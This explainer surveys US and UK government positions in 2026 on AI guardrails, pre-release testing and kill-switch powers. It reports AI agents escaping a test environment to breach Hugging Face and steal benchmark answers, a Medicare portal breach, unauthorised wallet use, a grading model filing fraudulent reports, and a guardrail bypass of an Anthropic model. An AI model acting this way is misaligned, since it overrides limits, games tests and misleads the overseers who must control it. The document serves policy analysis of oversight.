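# Government stances toward AI safety guardrails and shutdown mechanisms

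## What guardrails, mandatory testing and shutdown mechanisms are

An AI guardrail is any rule or technical limit meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm. A shutdown mechanism is a technical or physical means of stopping a system that is causing harm or appears about to. Since 2023 governments have argued over whether the law should require guardrails and shutdown mechanisms, and whether it should make companies test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. The debate mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. In 2026 frontier models often run as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers and networks without a person approving each step.

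Politicians tend to talk about "guardrails" without saying which rules they mean. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but gave no specifics, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures". In the UK House of Lords, Luciana Berger campaigns for the government to treat superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more capable than any human, as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she hoped to see "guardrails put in place". Any of them could have meant a filter inside a chatbot, a licence to train large models, or a power to switch them off, which are very different policies.

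### Rules, tests and powers to stop

Rules on how companies build and release AI models apply to the developer at all times, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The law sets in advance which developers it covers, often by the computing power used to train a model or by the company's revenue. Covered developers may have to publish a safety plan, protect the model's files from theft or report serious incidents to a regulator. In the United States, both Congress and the states can write such rules, and Congress can override state rules with a federal law, which is known as preemption. Companies also build technical guardrails without being legally required to. They train models to refuse some requests and run separate filters that block others. Companies can also loosen these guardrails, as OpenAI did in 2026 to measure how well its models could hack.

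Mandatory testing is a legal duty to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, either when a release is planned or at fixed intervals. The developer must arrange the test, but the evaluator may be its own staff, a private auditor or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for new AI legislation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the law to go further than Trump's executive order on AI and require tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, automated research and development, and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

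The American and British governments have mostly relied on voluntary frameworks, in which developers let officials test their models. Many companies had agreed by July to share models with US agencies, though no law required it, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a news report on the website of the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. In early August the administration set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. Its terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

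Testing, whether voluntary or mandatory, does not by itself stop the release of a model that does badly. Unless the law also lets someone else block the release, the developer decides what to do about the result.

An emergency shutdown power is the legal authority of an official or a court to order that a system be stopped in response to an incident or the threat of one. The clearest proposed example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the trigger would be either a loss-of-control event or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths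 or $100 million in damage.

A government can adopt any of these measures without the others. If it can order a shutdown but has no testing programme, it may not learn that a model is dangerous until an incident occurs. Testing may reveal the danger earlier, but a government with no power to stop the model can then rely only on persuasion.

### The mechanism and the order

"Kill switch" is the popular name for any means of stopping an AI system quickly, and people use it for both the equipment and the authority to order its use. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in November 2026, compares the equipment with the safety systems of refineries and chemical plants. In a refinery, the shutdown mechanism is the safety system that automatically halts the process when a reading such as pressure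 or temperature passes a fixed limit, for instance by closing a valve or cutting the fuel supply. The law determines whether a government inspector may order the plant to stop, and an inspector who gives the order still depends on somebody at the plant to carry it out.

The Kill Switch Act also separates the power to issue an order from the technical means of carrying it out. It would give the Secretary that power and require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Without this capability, an order might have no effect. Open-weight models show the difficulty most clearly, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. Even if the developer fully obeyed a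 court order to stop, the copies on other people's machines would keep running.

The refinery comparison is weaker when it comes to triggering a shutdown. A refinery's engineers set the limit in advance and know which valve will operate when it is reached. In an AI incident, an official would first have to find out where it is coming from, which available measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone must then check that the measure worked. The person able to stop the system may not work for its developer, since it can be stopped at points ranging from a single chip to a whole network. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a factory has one big switch, whereas for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration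 than a reality". He also expects that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In November 2023 the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but several governments and leading companies also agreed there to cooperate on testing new models before release. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no general power to stop the models, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. California's legislature passed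 a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The summits that followed Bletchley produced no binding rules.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, data and code (OpenAI, 2026). The company had been testing several models together on a benchmark of hacking ability, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models left the test environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also found that the models had used four accounts on other online services.

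Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI credits its own security team with noticing the activity, but by the account Ahmed relays, the agent had been outside its test area for a week before the company realized. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A shutdown mechanism therefore existed, at least for a model on the company's own machines, and OpenAI presents its use as the company's own measure. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI announced the incident. The draft is dated 13 July, so the idea predates the announcement, but the incident drew attention to it.

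In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September. He said in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information, but were still working out which other government systems it had affected. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three more systems were suspected of being affected, and that Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, largely because the company had taken months to tell the government, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.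 The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, had issued a public notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, two months before Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page created after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes all of them as misalignment, meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or takes actions that its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. The cases vary considerably in severity. In one that OpenAI marked as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In the latest, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses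 to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings.

Many of these cases came to light late. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. An emergency power is of little use against an incident that nobody has noticed, so a duty to monitor and report may matter as much as the power to shut a system down. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test and involved a prototype that was never meant for release, so a testing duty that begins with a planned release would not have covered that prototype. An intrusion of this kind would not easily meet the Kill Switch Act's thresholds of deaths and damage either, so somebody would have to decide that it counted as a loss of control.

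### The companies' call to slow down

In September the heads of the companies called for a slower pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed by lunchtime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening.

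Anthropic had already called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. The September essay added a scheme in which outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops at the companies and watch their safety practices from within, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted governments to help the leading companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He hoped for agreements with authoritarian governments too, starting with a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological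 weapons. He thought the hardest agreement to reach would be a speed limit on models that can build better versions of themselves.

None of this was a request for a government off switch, although Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches the following Monday. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation. Amodei said democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

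David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that the companies set the pace and could slow down whenever they liked. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated companies shape to their own advantage. It is a fair test, and the early evidence on it is thin. The companies had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman did say the same weekend that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which is a larger sacrifice than a post on X. Four days after the essay OpenAI added, in a statement that Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.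 (Alignment is the work of making models do what their developers intend.)

That Sunday, Trump replied that the warnings came from "negative forces" and concerned things that "won't happen". Other governments have taken quite different positions. The main official positions as of early December 2026 follow.

| Who | Official position |
|---|---|
| US administration | Keep the lead over China; review models before release under a voluntary framework |
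| UK government | Test frontier models through AISI; no country can switch AI off alone |
| Sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress | Require a shutdown mechanism and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use |
| Governor of California | Speed up independent oversight and work towards a kill switch, by executive order |
| European Union | Bind developers through standing duties in the AI Act |
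| South Korea and several US states | Bind developers through standing duties in their own statutes |
| China | Keep AI under state control at home; call for controllable AI abroad |

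## The US administration: keep the lead over China before binding rules

The Trump administration opposes binding safety rules for frontier models, mainly because it expects them to slow American developers and let China catch up. It prefers voluntary reviews. Yet in June 2026 it intervened without binding rules, making Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide and persuading OpenAI to hold back the general release of a third.

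### The argument from the lead

Trump made the argument briefly on 13 September 2026 at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. When a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang reported. According to the later version of their story, reporters on the flight back to Washington asked whether he was minimising the risks. He answered, "I'm not downplaying," and predicted that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot".

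Although these remarks were made to reporters at a golf tournament, they form a coherent argument once four premises are spelled out: that the lead in AI is decisive for a country's power, that binding rules would make the United States lose that lead, that winning would itself make AI less dangerous, and that any necessary guardrails can come later.

The AI Action Plan, which the administration adopted in July 2025, explains more fully why it considers the lead decisive. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economically and militarily, according to the government's online summary, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The ecosystem presumably includes chips, data centres and the businesses that build on them, as well as the models. If most of the world builds on American technology, a safety standard that Washington adopts later will reach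 most of the world, but if Chinese technology prevails, a strict American law will bind companies that matter less each year. This is the administration's best argument, and someone who takes the dangers of AI very seriously could accept it.

Trump's own wording is cruder, because it suggests a race with a finish line and one winner. He did not say what winning would mean or how anyone would know it had happened. If binding rules must wait until the race is over, and nobody can say when that will be, they may be delayed indefinitely.

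In its official texts, the administration repeatedly claims that rules would make the US lose its lead. Trump opened his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting the American lead to the industry's talent and to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Commerce Department had made the same argument in May 2025, when it announced the end of a Biden-era rule that restricted exports of AI chips and model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. Tests and approvals do take time, and a competitor can use that time. How much time they take, and whether it is enough to change who leads, are empirical questions that a later section examines.

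Superville and Tang also report Trump's view that winning would help address the risks. He did not explain how, but the June order suggests one way it could reduce cybersecurity risks. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and an adversary with the better model would find many of them first. The order directs agencies to get the strongest models, where appropriate, to defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry share the work of finding and patching flaws.

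The same reasoning does little to address loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal belonged to an American company, so the US lead did not prevent either incident. A faster pace also leaves developers less time to understand why their models do such things. The administration could answer that Washington can at least do something about an American accident, while Albanese was in a weaker position, having to complain to Altman about a breach of his own government's systems. That is a reason to have the companies in one's own country, but not to leave them without rules.

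Trump described himself as the only guardrail AI needs and called attempts to limit the technology part of a "sick conspiracy", according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, presumably referring to the events of June. On this view, the country does not need a rule written in advance, because a president who is willing to act can deal with each danger as it appears. A president can move faster than Congress and fit the response to the case, but he has to learn of the danger in time. Trump does not explain how he would have heard sooner of the cases that OpenAI disclosed months late.

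### Sacks, Johnson and Hassett

David Sacks wrote to the companies' leaders that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence is for you to agree not to ...". He has a point, since no law requires them to build it quickly.

Sacks's reply fits poorly with Trump's argument, by which a slowdown would hand China the lead whether Congress imposed it or the companies chose it. An administration that firmly believed this would urge the companies not to slow down at all. Perhaps Sacks was only calling a bluff, as his suspicion of regulatory capture suggests. He also did not address why the companies had not already slowed down. A company that slows down alone will lose customers and staff to its rivals, so each needs some assurance that the others will do the same, and Amodei had asked governments to help provide it.

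Speaker Johnson defends a more moderate version of this position. He too fears that the United States could "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China", which he calls a threat to national security. But he wants safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and he did not say the warnings won't come true. He proposed bringing industry leaders together for "one big meeting" to work out an answer. He called the matter a top priority for Congress but said nobody needed to panic. He did not name any measures he would support, so it is hard to tell how far his position differs from Trump's in practice.

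Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, sounded less dismissive than the president on the same Sunday. He expected the officials in charge of cyber and technology policy to meet that week about next steps, and he thought Trump would want to hear from worried members of Congress. Trump's remarks in Doonbeg were thus harsher than the working position of his staff, who had been setting up a review of frontier models since the spring.

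### The executive order of June 2026

That work began after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials then fought for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory a testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump signed the result, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

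Under the order, several agencies design a secret benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than a month.

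A developer may decline all of this, and the order gives nobody the power to forbid a release. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, points out that Trump could lawfully have created such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

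The clause is also narrower than it seems. It limits only the order's section on frontier models, and the order's general provisions preserve any authority that agencies hold under other laws. That includes the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the department complied with the order's wording, if not necessarily its spirit, when it used that power ten days later.

The review also has a narrow subject. The order selects models by their hacking ability alone, so a model that deceived its operators but hacked poorly would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a shift from AI safety (work to make models act in line with human values) to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take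 part, if the secret criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government's standards institute access to major models before and after release. The order added the NSA's role, a secret threshold and the selection of trusted partners. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump also required that any AI the national security agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The administration evidently thinks it reasonable to require controllable AI from its suppliers, though it will not require it of the industry by law.

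### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It ordered the company to stop every foreign national, in any country, from using its newest and strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, it cut off all users worldwide within hours.

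The administration's legal tool was export control, the law governing which goods and technologies may leave the country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period a new regulation needs. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. By combining the two, officials could require a licence before any foreigner used the models, even inside Anthropic's office. They had sent such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

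It is doubtful that the law permits such a broad ban. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines its legal basis. The department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a fixed list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied the ban to all foreigners and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

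The harder problem is what counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but Fable's users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Under the department's 2016 guidance, potential access to a technology is not a release, and officials have classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

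The department could reply that access leaks the technology, because a rival can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using it. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exempt that version. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model through the cloud is not a release.

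The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein relays, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's guardrails, here the technical limits that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. (The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic.) Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He said the weakness gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of these flaws and other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could also find them.

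Outsiders could not settle this because the government did not publish its evidence. They also had reason to suspect its motive. The Defense Department had been in dispute with Anthropic since February and had designated it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and how likely other models were to share it.

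On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The company restored access the next day. Lutnick acted after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. This is consistent with the government's claim that it wanted a specific weakness fixed, but also with Anthropic giving way to recover its newest models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

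### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

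A source told Axios that the reason for the staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration had not suddenly become stricter. It wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate for a model that strong. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that officials would approve customers case by case. They believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model.

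OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, saying in its announcement that it did so at the government's request. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI scheduled that launch for 9 July, a delay of about two weeks.

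Rozenshtein had noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which made the order against Anthropic look like a vendetta. But two weeks later officials also restrained OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, for a similar reason, though much more gently. OpenAI got a request and still had a limited launch, while Anthropic got an order and withdrew its two newest models from every user. The difference may reflect the companies' willingness to cooperate or the administration's feelings about them, and the public record doesn't show which.

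The Hugging Face break-in also shows the limits of reviewing a model before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, belongs to the series that the White House cleared. Officials had reportedly worried about what criminals and foreign governments might do with the model, so they had no particular reason to look at how it behaved in OpenAI's own tests.

### Why critics call it licensing

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting. By that definition, the United States has no licensing system for AI models, and the June order disclaims one. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the country has one in practice. He explained his reasoning in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in the title of an October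 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

Conner focuses on what the government controls in practice rather than on the legal form. Officials now set the standard that a strong model must meet, influence who gets it early, and in effect decide when the public may have it. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the steps work together because the treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused. When the White House then made a request to OpenAI, the company could legally say no, but it had just watched a rival lose its best models in an afternoon. A programme is voluntary "in name only", he writes, when the government punishes companies that do not comply. He says the practice became formal in July with the approval of GPT-5.6's broad launch.

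Critics friendlier to the industry reached the same conclusion sooner. *What Should Be Done*, a Foundation for American Innovation commentary of 26 June 2026, says its writer called the order an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and counts the cases of Anthropic and OpenAI as confirmation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the launch, with no formal test and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

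The evidence is limited to one order, which lasted 18 days, and one request, which delayed a launch by two weeks. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a model that is good at hacking, and it says it spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the preview. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the main claim, that a company with a very capable model would now be reckless to launch it without Washington's consent, seems right, and it does not depend on whether officials were justified in June.

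If so, the administration's objection to rules also applies to its own practice. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned at the end of June that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors develop and sell rival models. A statute with a published threshold would also cause delays, but developers could plan for them. Under the present system, they learn what is acceptable by asking or by getting a letter. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called this a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

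The administration can be defended against the charge of inconsistency. It objects to standing duties that bind every developer in advance, but has kept the freedom to act in the rare case where a model looks dangerous. On this view, two interventions in a month, both over within three weeks, burden the industry less than a permanent regime would. This defence fits Trump's description of himself as the guardrail, but it also means that how well the guardrail works depends on who is president and which companies he likes.

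### What the administration has not published

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting on the framework then agreed to it, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

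Trump's order makes the benchmark secret, plausibly because a published test of hacking ability would show hostile governments what American agencies look for. Developers could also train their models to score just below the threshold. The order does not make the framework itself secret. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" the framework to everyone, but gave no reason for the decision.

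The questions Conner found unresolved in October included whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to governments such as Britain's, whose AISI depends on developers giving it that access. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### The accord of December 2026

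Since Trump's remarks in Ireland, the chairs of his AI task force and the leaders of AI companies have set deadlines for four central goals of an accord between the government and the frontier developers. They set them on 3 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). External safety auditors must be hired by the end of the month.

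The accord seems to go beyond the June order, which dealt with hacking ability and assigned the testing to government agencies. Its use of outside auditors is close to what Amodei asked for in September, when Trump was blaming such warnings on negative forces. But the administration has not moved on binding rules, because the accord is explicitly nonbinding. A company that misses the deadline will not break any law, although after June it might reasonably expect the Commerce Department to contact it.

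## The UK government: no country can switch AI off alone

The British government also relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing, but it has far less power over them than the US government does. In June the US Commerce Department cut off users worldwide from two Anthropic models with a single letter, which no British minister could do. Ministers have cited this weakness as an argument against a shutdown power and, more recently, against compulsory testing. Yet in October 2026 they asked Parliament for new powers over the same foreign companies.

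### What AISI can do

Britain's influence over frontier models comes mostly from AISI, which the government founded in 2023. Its staff of more than 100 technical specialists test what the most advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. Developers give AISI access to models before release, but no law requires them to.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, examined the weaknesses of this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. In that case, the developer could release the model anyway, and ministers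 could do little more than complain.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a dedicated bill. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the dangers of advanced AI with ministers. In April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, called the idea of pausing AI development a "double betrayal".

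A pause would stop work on new models whether or not any had done harm, while a shutdown power would leave developers alone until an emergency. Someone could therefore agree with Kendall about a pause and still want ministers to have a shutdown power, so the power's supporters in Parliament needed a separate answer.

### Sobel's amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's cyber rules for essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. He worked on the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let the Secretary of State order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort during "AI security and operational emergencies". It also covers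 data centres' duties, drills and court challenges to shutdown orders.

Sobel's amendment targets the data centres where models run, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress targets developers. This suits the UK, which hosts data centres but whose courts cannot easily reach the companies that train most of the strongest models. It is also less precise, because a data centre may run a hospital's records and a bank's payments alongside the AI system that a minister wants to stop. Drills might teach operators how to cut off one customer without cutting off the rest.

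Under the amendment, an AI system would count as superintelligent if it could threaten national security on its own, evade human control "and upend international stability". ControlAI thinks this could be the first legal definition of the term anywhere. Most definitions compare a machine's abilities with a human's, whereas this one describes the damage it could do. That makes it easier for a security official to understand, but not necessarily to apply. A system must meet all three conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped oversight for a time, but nobody has suggested they could upend international stability. An official might not be able to show that a system met the third condition until it was too late to do much about it. The phrase "AI security and operational emergencies" is broader, and a minister would probably find it more useful.

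Sobel bases his case for the power on preparedness. He told The Telegraph that a superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable". He also wrote an article for ControlAI titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch".

The bill left the Commons without such a power. On 16 June, in the last Commons debate before the bill went to the Lords, MPs voted on other proposals about dependence on foreign technology. One would have made the government publish a strategy for reducing the risks, partly by supporting British alternatives. MPs rejected it by 255 votes to 77, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. A government can reduce its dependence without a statutory strategy, but this was a chance to commit to doing so,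 and ministers soon gave dependence on foreign models as their main reason for not regulating them.

### The peers' call and the bill to ban superintelligence

In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services, according to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This was a probing amendment, meant to make a minister explain whether the bill covered AI. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital companies that rely on AI to follow guidance from AISI, among others, when managing risks to their systems. That would have given AISI's advice some legal force for the first time.

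Peers then went further and asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. On this view, the other half of the problem is British companies' reliance on foreign technology.

The next day Sobel was due to present a separate measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain as a first step towards international rules. This ban is much closer to the pause that Kendall had rejected, because it would stop the work before any emergency. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Figueiredo thought the bill was unlikely to become law,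 as is usual for backbench MPs' bills without government support.

### "Cannot simply turn AI off"

The government, by then led by Andy Burnham, answered the call for a shutdown power on Friday 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay on slowing down. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

Byrne's committee also accepts the facts behind this argument. American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest models, and the committee describes these companies as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Chinese developers are also releasing more open-weight models, which are hard to control once people have downloaded them. A British order binds only people and machines in Britain, so it will not stop a dangerous system that runs in another country or in thousands of copies around the world.

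All of this seems right, and it shows that Britain could not end a global AI emergency alone. Whether a national shutdown power would still be useful depends on where the system is running.

Suppose first that an agent attacks British systems from a company's servers in the United States. The Australian Medicare breach was probably of this kind, and a power to shut down data centres in Australia would have done little about it. The Cabinet Office is right about this case, which is a likely one because American companies run many of the most capable agents.

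But the system might be running in a British data centre. An order to the data centre would not need the developer's consent, which would matter if the developer were slow to respond or disagreed that anything was wrong. An order would also work better than an appeal to the developer if a criminal had installed an open-weight model on rented machines, because the data centre's operator might be the only party able to stop that copy.
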